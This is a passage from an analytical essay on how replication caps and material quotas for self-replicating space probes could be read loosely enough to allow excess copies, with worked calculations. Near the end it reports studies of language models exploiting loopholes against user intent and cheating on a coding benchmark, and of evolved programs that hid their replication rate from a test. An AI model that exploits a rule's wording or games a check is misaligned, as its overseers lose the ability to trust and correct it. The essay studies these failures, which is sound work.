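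The rule must also specify when to assign the object. In the 1,000 years that Freitas's factory needs to grow and build a probe, 3I/ATLAS travels about 12,000 au (own calculation). A probe building a copy on such an object could start in one star's unit and finish in another's, or in none. If the object is assigned only at the start, the finished copy then counts against the wrong star. Assigning it only at the end may mean that the probe is not allowed to finish after centuries of work.

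Treating each object as its own unit avoids these changes because the unit moves with the object. But every comet-sized visitor then brings its own allowance of probes into a system that may already be at its limit. Leaving visitors unassigned has the same effect unless the rule forbids probes from copying themselves on unassigned matter.

### Probes that feed on interstellar gas

Some proposed probes would not need a comet. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) assume that a probe builds a copy of itself from material it gathers from the gas between stars. When the probe reaches a star, it releases the copy without stopping to mine, and the two leave for different stars. In a simulation of 200,000 stars, self-replicating probes finished exploring in 1 million to 10 million years, 100 to 1,000 times faster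 than a single probe.

Nicholson and Forgan prevent duplicate visits by giving every probe an always-current record of where the others have been and are going. This works like an occupancy rule of one visit per star, but they acknowledge that it is unrealistic because information cannot travel faster than light. It also doesn't limit copying, which continues throughout the flight. To do that, an occupancy rule would have to specify whether copying counts as happening where the probe gathers the material, builds the copy or releases it.

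Gathering enough gas would be difficult. If the gas contains one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, a probe crossing a parsec sweeps up only about 50 milligrams for each square metre of its scoop. To collect 800 kilograms over that distance, roughly the mass of Voyager 1, it would need a scoop more than 4 kilometres wide (own calculation). Most of the gas would be hydrogen and helium, so metals would still be scarce.

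Osmanov (2019), in *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes*, avoids needing a large scoop by making the probes tiny. Each is a sphere with a radius of a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, flying at one per cent of the speed of light through a cloud with 10,000 atoms per cubic centimetre. Small probes have more surface area relative to their mass, so each gathers enough material to copy itself in about six years. Osmanov calculates that 100 probes would become about 6 × 10³³ after crossing about a parsec. But at this speed and doubling time, they would need roughly 650 years and two parsecs to reach that number. After one parsec there would be about 7 × 10¹⁷ (own calculation).

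The model also gives the probes the density of graphene, a form of carbon, but has them feed on hydrogen, and Osmanov does not explain how they turn hydrogen into carbon. Osmanov calculates that a centimetre-sized probe would gain less than 0.1 per cent in mass while travelling a parsec, and that the largest probe that could multiply tenfold in a cloud two parsecs wide would have a radius of about three thousandths of a millimetre. Osmanov concludes that large probes would have to land on rocky planets to copy themselves. That counts against Nicholson and Forgan's assumption, unless their probes carry enormous scoops.

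None of the three rulings suits gas well. Treating a gas cloud as one unit creates a new boundary problem, because the cloud has no sharp edge, and it may contain many stars that are already units of their own. If gas belongs to the nearest star, a probe flying between two stars uses gas from both systems. Leaving gas unassigned fits the physics better, since stars do not hold most of the gas that drifts past them, but then a cap per star system does not cover Osmanov's probes. Under the density cap of five probes per cubic parsec, 100 original probes that started in the same cubic parsec could make no copies.

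### The three rulings compared

The table covers the region within 10 parsecs of the Sun. The second column adds five probes for each body to the 1,680 allowed by counting star systems. The comet figure assumes 100 billion comets per solar mass of stars (own calculation).

| Matter | Extra probes if each body is its own unit | How long a body keeps the same nearest star | What the energy test leaves unassigned |
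|---|---|---|---|
| Comets in stars' clouds | About 60 trillion | About 5 million years at 20,000 au from its star; 200,000 years at 100,000 au | Comets that have gained enough energy to leave |
| Rogue planets of at least a third of the Earth's mass | 1,700 to 91,000 | About 30,000 years | Practically all |
| Interstellar objects at least as large as 3I/ATLAS | About a billion billion | About 30,000 years | All |
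| Interstellar gas | No definite number | Depends on its motion | Nearly all |

The totals for comets and interstellar objects would rise further if smaller bodies counted. *Nucleus and Postperihelion Activity of Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* considers two ways the number of interstellar objects might fall as size increases. Under these, halving the minimum diameter would multiply the number of units by four or eight (own calculation).

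## What is the total of which a material quota is a share?

A quota rule doesn't count places, so its designers can ignore whether Alpha Centauri is one unit or three, but they must specify what material the quota is a share of. "No more than one per cent of the local material" could refer to the asteroids, the comets or everything that orbits the star. Everything that orbits the Sun has about a million times the mass of the asteroids alone.

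### One per cent of what?

*Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun* (Menichella 2026) combines spacecraft measurements, surveys and models into a list of masses. The Sun has 99.86 per cent of the total. The rest is about 462 times the Earth's mass, and 96 per cent of that is in the four giant planets. The table gives the number of probes that one per cent of each stock would make (own calculation), using Barlow's figure of 10¹⁰ kilograms for a probe with its fuel.

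| Stock | Mass (Earth = 1) | Probes from one per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 0.0004 | 2.4 billion |
| Kuiper belt (icy bodies beyond Neptune) | 0.02 | 120 billion |
| Scattered disc (icy bodies on longer orbits) | 0.05 | 300 billion |
| Moons | 0.108 | 640 billion |
| Four rocky planets | 2.07 | 12 trillion |
| Oort cloud | About 10 (1 to 100) | 60 trillion (6 to 600 trillion) |
| Four giant planets | 444.6 | 2,700 trillion |
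| Everything except the Sun | 462 | 2,800 trillion |
| The Sun | 333,000 | 2 million trillion |

One per cent of the moons would supply more probes than there are stars in the Galaxy, by Barlow's count of 400 billion.

A colony in Barlow's paper would need far less material. It would build a factory and perhaps 10,000 probes, using "at most a handful of minor planets and comets". The probes would have a total mass of 10¹⁴ kilograms, one 24-millionth of the asteroid belt's mass. A single rocky body less than five kilometres across would contain that much. One per cent of the belt, the smallest stock in the table, would be enough for 240,000 times as many probes (own calculation).

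Combining the stocks into one total is worse. One per cent of the solar system's mass, excluding the Sun, is 4.6 Earth masses. The asteroid belt, Kuiper belt, scattered disc, moons and rocky planets together contain only about 2.3. The probes could therefore use up all of them, including the Earth, and still have about half their quota left (own calculation).

A separate quota for each stock would prevent this, and designers could go further and treat every body as its own stock. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes conservation proposals in which people have duties towards the planet or moon itself. With a limit of one per cent per body, Barlow's colony would need a rocky body about 21 kilometres across, or several smaller ones (own calculation). No asteroid would disappear, but the colony would have to mine across more rock.

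Even when a quota is a share of a named stock, the boundaries of that stock must be defined. Some asteroids lie outside the main belt, either near the Earth or in groups whose orbits are tied to Jupiter's, and counting them would add 11 per cent to the belt's mass. Counting the scattered disc as part of the Kuiper belt would multiply the Kuiper belt's mass by 3.5 (own calculation).

### How would a probe weigh the stock?

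Astronomers estimate the asteroid belt's mass from its pull on the planets. Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018), in *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*, fitted a model of the Solar System to about 800,000 observations of planets and spacecraft from between 1913 and 2015. The model treats the 301 largest asteroids individually and represents the rest by 180 points moving on three circles. The resulting estimate of the belt's mass has an uncertainty of less than one per cent.

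The same method gives a less certain mass for the Kuiper belt. Pitjeva and Pitjev report an error of 1.5 per cent, but *Mass of the Kuiper Belt* (2018), which gets the same mass from the same planetary model, reports 18 per cent. Menichella allows 30 per cent, because a survey that counted the objects found less mass. Menichella's wider range seems safer, and would mean that one per cent of the Kuiper belt holds enough material for between 84 billion and 155 billion probes (own calculation).

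A newly arrived probe would have no such record of observations. It could put radio beacons on or around the planets and track them for the 500 years that Freitas's factory takes to grow, but the factory would have to start mining long before the probe could calculate its quota.

Weighing a comet cloud is much harder. Published masses for the outer Oort cloud range from 0.75 to about 100 Earth masses, though the highest figures date from the 1980s and assume that Halley's comet is typical. For the inner cloud, which may be heavier, there are only models. According to Menichella, the inner cloud accounts for 98 per cent of the uncertainty in the Solar System's total mass without the Sun, but the total is probably between 449 and 642 Earth masses because the planets make up most of it. This total is therefore easier to measure than the comet cloud alone, but a quota based on it would let probes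 use up the Earth.

### How much of the stock can a probe use?

A quota could be a share of only the material that the probe can reach. *Feasibility Study for the Quantitative Assessment of Mineral Resources in Asteroids* (Keszthelyi, Hagerty and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the US Geological Survey's method for estimating mineral resources on Earth would work in space. The method first marks out an area where deposits could exist and miners could reach them. It then separately estimates the number, size and quality of the deposits.

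For asteroids, they define the area by delta-v, the change in speed a spacecraft needs to move from one orbit to another. Their limit is 7 kilometres per second from low Earth orbit. This includes most objects between the Earth and Mars but excludes the whole asteroid belt, so one per cent of the "reachable" asteroids would include none of the belt's material.

A probe from another star would not start in low Earth orbit. If "reachable" means within a certain delta-v of the probe's current position, the stock changes whenever the probe moves, and it grows when the probe builds a better engine.

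Rock that probes can reach may still be useless to them. *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?* (Elvis 2013) uses "ore" in the miners' sense of material that is worth the cost of extracting. It estimates the share of near-Earth objects that contain platinum-group ore by multiplying three fractions. About 4 per cent are of the right metallic type, half of those are rich enough, and 2.5 per cent are in orbits that can be reached with a delta-v of no more than 4.5 kilometres per second. The result is one in 2,000, or about 10 of the 20,000 near-Earth objects larger than 100 metres.

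A quota of one per cent allows 200 asteroids if the total is all 20,000 objects, but only a tenth of one asteroid if the total is the 10 with ore. Raising the delta-v limit to 5.7 kilometres per second increases the number with ore to about 100. If the resource is water, about 9,000 objects qualify, because bodies as small as 18 metres across are worth mining. Elvis calls these numbers highly uncertain. They are also upper limits, because they assume that extraction always works.

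A probe doesn't sell what it mines, so its ore is any material that contains an element it needs in a form it can extract. In Freitas's design, the scarcest of these elements is molybdenum, which makes up 1.6 parts per million of the moon's rock. Extracting it accounts for about two-thirds of all the ore the factory processes. One per cent of the asteroid belt's molybdenum would be enough for about 600,000 of these probes, whereas one per cent of the belt's total mass would be enough for 2.4 billion (own calculation).

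Most of Barlow's 10¹⁰ kilograms per probe is fuel, since the figure comes from Freitas's design, which burns deuterium and helium-3 (a light form of helium) from a giant planet's atmosphere. Asteroids contain so little helium-3 that fuelling a single probe would take about five asteroid belts (own calculation). Each probe therefore draws on both asteroids and a giant planet's atmosphere, and a quota on asteroids does not limit the larger part of its mass. Freitas also considers taking the fuel from comets. On a cautious estimate of their helium-3, one per cent of the Oort cloud would fuel about 2.6 million probes, not the 60 trillion in the table (own calculation).

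Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that concentrating the useful elements is much harder than mining. On Earth, this step relies on gravity, water and air. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which must themselves be made in a furnace. Marinko also notes that a 1980 NASA study assumed a factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of its own parts. The remaining parts, including computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation, are the hardest to make.

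Readers replied that some asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel, and that some meteorites are 3 to 5 per cent organic material, from which a probe might make insulation. The reply about iron is sound, since Keszthelyi and colleagues report that metallic asteroids consist almost entirely of iron-nickel alloy and that this alloy makes up as much as a quarter of some carbon-rich meteorites. But this does not show how a probe would get molybdenum or chips. Marinko asks for a flowsheet, a step-by-step account of a process with all its inputs. One reader sees no difficulty in drawing one up but does not provide one.

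If Marinko is right, the usable stock is zero for now, and so is any quota defined as a share of it. If probes can later extract more elements, the usable stock and the quota will both grow, even though the asteroids are the same.

### One eighth of the Solar System

The best-developed proposal for a material quota was written for people rather than probes. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that humanity should use no more than one eighth of the Solar System's "exploitable materials" as long as economic growth is exponential. They choose an eighth because it leaves room for three doublings, to a quarter, a half and then all of the materials.

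They assume growth of 3.5 per cent a year, which doubles the use of resources every 20 years and roughly matches the growth of iron production since 1800. An eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is more than a million times the Earth's known reserves of iron ore, but a millionfold increase takes only 20 doublings, or 400 years. People would then have 60 years to stop increasing their use before the belt's iron ran out. Starting from 2.2 billion tonnes a year, the world's ore output in 2016, growth at this rate would use up an eighth of the belt's iron in about 410 years (own calculation), which is close to their figure.

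Larger stocks add little time. Elvis and Milligan estimate that the Kuiper belt would allow another 60 years of growth and the Oort cloud another 80. These figures are too low, because Elvis and Milligan put the asteroid belt at half a per cent of the Earth's mass when it is closer to a twentieth of a per cent. With the masses in the table, the Kuiper belt adds about 110 years and the Oort cloud about another 180 (own calculation), so a stock 25,000 times larger than the asteroid belt lasts less than 300 years longer.

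The total depends on what counts as "exploitable". Elvis and Milligan exclude the Sun, and would also exclude Jupiter if its gravity makes its material too hard to remove. An eighth of the mass outside the Sun is 58 Earth masses if Jupiter is included and 18 if it isn't (own calculation). Freitas's probe gets its fuel from a giant planet, so Jupiter would be exploitable for the probe even if human miners decided it wasn't for them.

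Elvis and Milligan prefer to measure use by surface area for planets and large moons, where damage to the surface matters most, and by mass for asteroids. The four largest asteroids, which hold about 62 per cent of the belt's mass, could fall under either measure. The default limit is an eighth of each "sector", meaning a place or group of objects, but restraint in one sector can offset heavy use in another. If two comparable sectors are 25 and 75 per cent used, the overall figure is 50 per cent. Material from Ceres, the largest asteroid, might count double to encourage miners to go elsewhere.

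They expect interested parties to negotiate which sectors are comparable. A probe would need the outcome in its instructions, including how many square kilometres of a moon count as equal to a tonne of asteroid.

Their reason for choosing an eighth applies only partly to probes. Economies need a long warning because they change course slowly, but a machine with a working counter can stop at once. The warning would matter if people had to notice a fault and order the machine to stop. While Freitas's factory grows, its mass doubles about every 52 years, so the three doublings from an eighth to the whole take about 156 years. In that time, a colony 20 light-years away could exchange messages with Earth almost four times, but one 100 light-years away could not complete a single exchange (own calculation).

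### A share of the original stock or of what remains?

Suppose each arriving group of probes may take a tenth of the stock. If this means a tenth of the original amount, ten arrivals use up everything. If it means a tenth of what each group finds, the amount left after *n* arrivals is

remaining = *S* × (1 − *q*)^*n*

where *S* is the original stock and *q* is the share. With *q* at a tenth, less than half remains after seven arrivals and less than a tenth after 22. With *q* at one per cent, it takes 69 arrivals to use half the stock and 230 to use nine-tenths (own calculation). The stock never quite reaches zero, but no minimum protects it either. To keep nine-tenths of the material permanently, the rule must set a single limit of one tenth for all arrivals together.

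"Original" also needs a date. Menichella reports that the asteroid belt was once 150 to 250 times as massive as it is today, before Jupiter's gravity drove most of it away. One per cent of that early belt is 1.5 to 2.5 times the mass of the whole belt today (own calculation). If "original" refers to the early belt, a probe could use up every asteroid and stay within its quota.

The total should sensibly be measured when the first probe arrives, but later probes would then need that measurement. If the record were lost, they might not be able to reconstruct it. Ellery argues that traces of asteroid mining would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. A newcomer that mistook the remaining material for the original stock would take its full share of what was left. Repeated losses of the record would turn a fixed limit into the shrinking series above.

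### Imported, recycled and returned material

Some probes would bring part of their material with them. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a small probe that could make about 70 per cent of its mass from local material. The first probe would carry the microchips and other electronics for its copies. If the quota counts only local material, it allows about 43 per cent more copies than if it counts each copy's full mass (own calculation). The probe would run out of chips long before it had used one per cent of any asteroid belt, so the supply of chips would limit copying more reliably than the quota.

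Raw material from outside is harder to classify. Elvis and Milligan estimate very roughly that interstellar asteroids bring a million tonnes a year into the Solar System. If imports are exempt from the quota, a machine that caught all of this could build one of Barlow's probes every 10 years. If imports become part of the local stock and the quota is one per cent, they allow one more probe every 1,000 years (own calculation). It is also unclear which star's stock is reduced when a probe uses a comet that might belong to either of two stars.

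Probes also take material away with them. If the quota limits the material in use at any one time, each launch therefore frees part of the quota. A factory could use its whole quota, launch everything it had built and start again. A rule that counts all the material ever taken prevents this.

Recycling complicates the choice. Elvis and Milligan count only fresh material, so a colony that reuses material reaches the limit more slowly. Under this rule, a colony could rebuild worn-out probes forever without using more of its quota. That would be harmless if the designers want to protect asteroids, but not if they want to limit the total number of probes a colony builds. But recycling would not replace the fuel, which is about 94 per cent of the launch mass of Freitas's probe.

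Nearly all the ore that Freitas's factory digs up becomes waste. If this waste is counted as part of the stock again, the next probe to arrive will find almost all the original mass but little of the molybdenum. A quota based on mass would then let it dig up material it can't use. If the waste is not counted as part of the stock again, the first factory will use up its quota much sooner.

Moving material between stocks causes similar errors. If a probe tows an asteroid into orbit around a planet, the asteroid could count as a moon. If the probe then measured each stock again, the allowance for moons would rise, even though the system had gained no material.

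### Does the local supply limit copying at all?

Ellery argues that it hardly does. The argument uses a standard equation from biology, in which the growth rate per individual is

growth rate = *r* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *r* is the growth rate when resources are plentiful, *N* is the population, and *K* is the carrying capacity, the largest population the surroundings can support. Ellery reasons that a planetary system contains far more material than probes need for copying. *N*/*K* therefore stays close to zero, and the speed of copying depends on how fast the machines work.

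The numbers support this for a colony like Barlow's. At 10¹⁰ kilograms per probe, the asteroid belt could supply about 240 billion probes, so building 10,000 would slow growth by only one part in 24 million. If the ore that Freitas's factory must process is counted, the belt could supply about 40 million probes, still 4,000 times what the colony needs (own calculation). If Marinko's doubts about extraction are justified, the usable capacity could be much smaller.

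Ellery's argument also assumes that the machines stop or move on. If Freitas's factory kept doubling its mass every 52 years, it would outweigh the asteroid belt about 2,700 years after landing (own calculation).

If Ellery is right, a quota of one per cent would have no effect on an ordinary colony. To hold a colony to 10,000 probes, the quota would have to be about 0.000004 per cent of the asteroid belt. Scarcity would barely slow the machines as they approached a larger quota, since copying at one per cent of capacity would be only one per cent slower than at the start. The machines would therefore have to rely entirely on their own count to stop at the quota.

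The same percentage would also allow very different numbers of probes at different stars. If another star's asteroid belt had kept as much mass as the Sun's originally had, one per cent of that mass would allow 360 billion to 600 billion probes, compared with 2.4 billion for the Sun's belt today (own calculation).

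## How can a probe obey the rule and still make too many copies?

A probe can work perfectly, obey its rule as written and still make more copies than its designers intended, because the rule allows more than they realised. This is *lawful over-replication*. It can happen when a double star counts as two systems, or when a comet belongs to no star. Some ambiguities in the rule multiply the total number of probes by a small, fixed factor, while others remove the limit.

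### Mutation, damage and disobedience

Most warnings about runaway probes concern mutation, in which a copying error changes the instructions. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough to stop altered copies from working. A checksum is a number calculated from the instructions, and it comes out differently if they have changed. Ellery also relies on error correction. Another safeguard, cutting off centrally supplied resources, would not work on an interstellar probe. Neither a checksum nor error correction helps when the rule itself is badly worded.

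Accumulated damage has the opposite effect, leaving the designers with too few probes. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) uses a simple model in which a probe's quality falls to *q*^*n* after *n* generations, where *q* is slightly less than one. Copying slows as quality falls, and stops below a critical level. In one example, with stars 5 light-years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light-years from home, or about 45 hops (own calculation).

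A probe disobeys when it does something its rule forbids. An inspector could detect this by comparing the probe's actions with the rule. If a probe made too many copies while obeying the rule, that comparison would show no violation, so the inspector would also need to know what the designers had meant. Forethought lists both dangers for its nightwatchmen: rogue actors might exploit gaps in the code or alter the code itself.

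### A model region of 100 systems

In this example, a region has 100 star systems, 140 stars and 20 rogue planets per star, and the rule allows ten probes per unit. The ratio of 1.4 stars per system is close to the 1.36 stars and brown dwarfs per system within 10 parsecs of the Sun. *Free-Floating planet Mass Function from MOA-II 9-year survey* (Sumi, Koshimoto and colleagues, 2023) estimates 21 rogue or very wide-orbit planets per star, with a range of 8 to 44. The table gives the totals (own calculation).

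| What counts as one unit | Units | Probes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A system | 100 | 1,000 |
| A star | 140 | 1,400 |
| A star or rogue planet | 2,940 | 29,400 |
| A system, with no rule for matter outside systems | 100 | No cap |

The figure of 29,400 is uncertain. Sumi and colleagues' range gives 12,600 to 63,000, and Guo and colleagues' model, with 1.2 rogue planets per star, gives about 3,100 (own calculation).

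In the last row, suppose one probe settles on a rogue planet and its descendants double in number every 1,000 years, the time Barlow allows between a probe's arrival and its factory's first launches. They outnumber the 1,000 intended probes after 10 doublings and pass 29,400 after 15. They stop multiplying only when they run out of material. Sumi and colleagues put the combined mass of rogue planets at about 80 Earth masses per star. If each probe takes as much ore as Freitas's factory digs up, the model's rogue planets could supply about 1,100 trillion probes, which would take 50 doublings, or 50,000 years. With Guo and colleagues' estimate of 18 Earth masses per star, the material would run out only about two doublings sooner (own calculation).

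Growth would probably slow before then. Freitas and Merkle point out that when machines stand side by side on a surface, soon only those at the edge have room to copy themselves. Their number then grows with the square of time, unless some start copying themselves at distant sites. Rogue planets are also dark, so Freitas's fusion-powered probe could use them but a solar-powered factory could not.

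### Six routes to an excess

A probe can obey the rule and still make too many copies if it treats each star in a double star as a separate system. Suppose the limit is ten probes per system. Once star A has ten, a newcomer finds none at star B and copies itself until there are ten there too, so the system has 20 probes where the designers wanted ten. Copying stops when every star has ten probes, so the total can't exceed ten times the number of stars in the system.

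Under a quota rule, two colonies can each take their full quota from the same deposit. Suppose each colony may use one per cent of everything that orbits its star, and a belt of asteroids circles both stars of a close pair, A and B. The colony at A takes one per cent of the belt. The colony at B counts the same belt as part of its own stock, takes another one per cent and records it separately. Neither has exceeded its quota, but the belt has lost two per cent. Colonies at three stars that share a comet cloud could take three per cent of it.

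If a probe finds every nearby star full, it may travel to a rogue planet, which isn't assigned to any star system. Before copying itself there, the probe checks how many probes are already in "this star system", but the check returns no number. If the software treats a missing number as zero, the probe copies itself. Its copies run the same check there and get the same result, no matter how many of them there are.

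A probe can carry material across a boundary without a rogue planet, as long as some space belongs to no unit. Most of the volume near the Sun qualifies, because it lies outside every star's tidal region. The rule forbids copying in a full system but not mining there, so a probe can mine an asteroid in a full system, make the parts for a copy, fly them out past the boundary and assemble them there. At one per cent of the speed of light, travelling 100,000 au takes about 160 years (own calculation), much less time than building the probe. Both probes can then go back for more material. By repeating this, the probes could use up all the matter in the system, including matter that the definition clearly assigns to it.

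If the cap applies to each bound group, a wide pair that separates becomes two groups, and the star without probes gets a new cap of its own. This would be rare in the model. At the rate Correa-Otto and Gil-Hutton found for wide pairs, 40 pairs would produce one split in about 900 million years (own calculation). Even if every pair separated, the total would rise only to 1,400, the limit when each star is counted separately.

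Passing stars cause a similar error when the rule assigns each comet to the nearest star. During a pass like that of Gliese 710, about 17 per cent of the Sun's comets would be nearer to the other star. Suppose the limit is ten probes per system and ten are working on comets scattered through the Sun's cloud. About two would count towards the other star, so the Sun's count would fall to eight and the rule would allow two more copies. When the star left, the Sun would have 12 probes. Another such pass would again remove about two from the count, leaving ten, so no probe could copy itself (own calculation).

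This assumes that the visiting star is already full. If it is empty, probes on the Sun's comets can make ten more copies under its allowance during the pass. The copies stay with the Sun, and the star leaves with its full allowance still available. Each empty visitor could add ten probes, but empty stars become scarce once probes have settled a region.

The last route is for two *lineages*, each a probe and its descendants, to use different catalogues. In Barlow's scheme, every colony surveys its neighbourhood with its own telescopes. One colony might record a close pair as two stars while another records a single star, and each would pass its catalogue on to its copies. Updates from Earth would not keep the catalogues identical. Barlow suggests that small probes could carry them at a tenth of the speed of light, in case radio is too slow for so much data. An update would then take about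 a million years to cross the Galaxy (own calculation), and lineages would be using different editions in the meantime.

The number of extra probes depends on how the two catalogues' units fit together. If one catalogue counts systems and the other counts stars, the total cannot exceed the larger allowance, because every star is inside a system. If the catalogues have units that only partly overlap, each lineage can place up to ten probes in each of its own units. Two catalogues of 100 units each could then allow up to 2,000 probes (own calculation).

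Both limits assume that each lineage counts the other's probes. If a probe counts only the machines registered under its own catalogue's entry for a place, every lineage gets its own full allowance. If colonies also keep producing new catalogues, the total number of probes has no cap. O'Neill's Replicators would avoid this, provided that every lineage recognised the same beacon.

### Which ambiguities bring back exponential growth?

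If every new copy uses up a place in some unit, the total stays limited because the places eventually run out. A poor definition of the unit then changes only the number of places. But if a copy leaves the count unchanged, the rule that allowed it also allows the next one, and growth can continue until the material runs out. The table shows whether each copy in the model uses up a place (own calculation).

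| Route | Does each copy use up an allowance? | Limit in the model |
|---|---|---|
| One system counted as several units | Yes | 1,400 probes |
| Two quotas charged to one deposit | Yes | 1.4 per cent of the material instead of 1 per cent, if companion stars share everything |
| Copying on unassigned matter | No | Only the supply of material |
| Material carried across a boundary | No | Only the supply of material |
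| Fresh count after a pair separates | Yes | 1,400 probes |
| Fresh count as a full star passes | Yes | About 1,200 probes |
| Different catalogues | Only if lineages count each other's probes | 1,400 to 2,000 probes for two lineages |

The same difference appears in how fast the probes multiply. Freitas and Merkle explain that a population spreading through space cannot grow faster than it can reach new sites. If the probes spread at speed *V* for a time *t*, through sites with a density of *d* per unit of volume, and the rule allows *c* probes per site, then

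total = *c* × *d* × (4/3)π(*Vt*)³

Counting stars instead of systems multiplies *d* by 1.4, and counting rogue planets as well multiplies it by about 29, but in both cases the total still grows with the cube of time. Freitas and Merkle list four conditions for continuous exponential growth: plentiful inputs, unrestricted disposal of outputs, room to move, and no high mortality, predators or programmed limits. An occupancy rule is a programmed limit, so where it does not apply, exponential growth can resume for as long as the other conditions hold.

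The most important choice is therefore how the rule treats matter that isn't assigned to any unit. Material carried across a boundary is the next most important problem, because it makes any gap between units dangerous even if there are few rogue planets. Lineages that ignore each other's probes could also do serious harm, but only if new catalogues keep appearing. The difference between a star and a system, which the published proposals don't settle, matters much less.

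### The case that fixed factors are harmless

Designers could reasonably ignore a factor of 1.4. Wiley's and Barlow's estimates of the number of stars in the Galaxy already differ by a factor of four, and Barlow allows spare probes at each star in case of accidents. The extra probes would use little material. By Barlow's figure for a probe with its fuel, 29,400 probes have a total mass of about 3 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, as much as a rocky asteroid less than seven kilometres across. They would also add little risk of mutation, since even 29 times Wiley's 100 billion copyings would be about 1/3,400 of the number of cell divisions in a human lifetime (own calculation).

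Designers can also lower the cap to allow for the loosest interpretation. In the model, a cap of seven probes per unit allows at most 980 probes, even if every star counts as a separate unit, but a system with one star then gets only seven probes instead of ten.

Lowering the cap doesn't work if each rogue planet is a unit, because even one probe per unit gives 2,940. Several small factors can also combine. If two lineages both count by star and ignore each other's probes, the total is 2,800. That total would hardly matter to designers who wanted to protect asteroids, but it would matter to those who wanted to limit how many colonies they supervised. A factor of two or so seems harmless if the designers allow for it in advance, but a factor of 29 is acceptable only if their sole concern is material.

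### Does a probe have to look for the loophole?

Some routes require planning. A probe probably wouldn't carry parts out of a full system and assemble them beyond the boundary unless it was looking for a way to keep copying. Planning could also make passing stars more dangerous. If the probes moved to the comets on the side where a star was about to pass, the Sun's count could drop to zero, and the rule would allow ten new copies each time this happened.

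Barlow suggests limiting the probes' intelligence, since they need great skill at a narrow range of tasks but not human initiative. Less intelligent probes would be less likely to look for loopholes deliberately. Wiley, by contrast, expects a highly intelligent probe to recognise when its offspring are dangerously abnormal. But offspring that follow the rule are not abnormal, so the probe would have to work out what its designers intended and put that ahead of the rule's wording.

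Experiments with language models suggest that understanding the intention behind a rule may not be enough to make a probe follow it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with a user who asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B handed over only one object, although in a separate test it always answered that the user wanted more than one. Other models usually handed over more, and behaviour can change quickly between versions. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) confirmed cheating on one coding benchmark in 73 per cent of the tasks compared for Anthropic's Fable 5, but in only 11 per cent for Fable 5.1. The models that Choi and colleagues tested had a goal that conflicted with the user's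 request, and a probe built to copy itself as widely as its rule allows would be in a similar position.

Probes could over-replicate without changing their instructions or trying to evade them if lineages interpret the rule differently. Suppose 999 probes treat unassigned matter as forbidden and one treats it as free to use. The 999 have filled their units and stopped copying themselves. If the descendants of the one double in number every 1,000 years, they make up 99.9 per cent of all probes after 20,000 years (own calculation).

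Selection also favours looser readings at double stars. A probe that counts by system stops when it finds ten probes at star A, but one that counts by star goes on to fill star B. If the lineage that counts by star arrives first and fills both stars, the lineage that counts by system has no room at either. Here selection can raise the total only to the 1,400 that the looser reading allows. Designers should therefore judge a rule by the loosest reading that any lineage might adopt, even if nearly all lineages read it as intended.

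*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies similar reasoning to interstellar colonists. If their values vary, their colonies act independently and nobody enforces property rights over unclaimed stars, the frontier will eventually consist of those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, whatever the first colonists wanted. The comparison with probes is imperfect because selection at Hanson's frontier favors speed. Stopping to copy on rogue planets might slow a lineage down, so a loose reading of the rule would help mainly behind the frontier, where unused matter remains.

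Selection also requires differences that copies inherit. Wiley's checksum could keep the rule identical in every probe, but it would not detect differences between catalogues that colonies compiled from their own observations. A checksum on the catalogue would not show whether a close pair was one star or two.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which programs evolved to get around a limit on replication. Charles Ofria wanted to stop computer programs that copied themselves and sometimes mutated from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, the system tested the new program in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The replication rate eventually rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

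Ofria then varied the inputs at random, but this only partly worked. Some programs now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their replication. One that skipped them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that replicated faster than its ancestors.

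Ofria's programs had no intentions, so a population can get around a limit on copying without any member trying to. But those programs mutated freely, while error correction would suppress most mutations in probes. Lehman and colleagues also chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection does not show how often such failures happen.

If every probe interpreted the rule identically, selection could not favor one interpretation over another, but every probe would share any mistake. Forethought describes the same dilemma for its nightwatchmen. Identical ones would all share a bug, while a variety of designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. One flawed design could be enough to defeat a copying rule if it treated unassigned matter as free to use, because its descendants would soon outnumber all the other probes.

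## Has unclear ownership of shared deposits led to lawful overuse on Earth?

People have fought for more than a century over mines and oil fields whose legal boundaries did not match the deposits underground. In Texas oil fields, the mismatch led to lawful overuse on a large scale, while in Montana copper mines it led mainly to fights over who owned the ore. Space law leaves similar questions open, though no company has yet mined an asteroid and nobody has had to enforce a copying rule on probes.

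### The apex rule in Butte, Montana

The US Mining Act of 1872 lets the owner of a claim follow a vein down under a neighbour's land if the top of the vein, called its apex, lies inside the claim. The rule is still in force. Under the U.S. Code's *Locators' rights of possession and enjoyment* (2023), the owner must stay between vertical planes drawn through the two ends of the claim and may not go onto the surface of the neighbour's land.

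Mining claims usually measured 1,500 by 600 feet, with the long side along the vein (Hovis 1991, *The Extralateral Right in British Columbia and the Western United States*). A vein that starts in the middle of such a claim and slopes at 45 degrees passes under the neighbour's land at a depth of 300 feet (own calculation).

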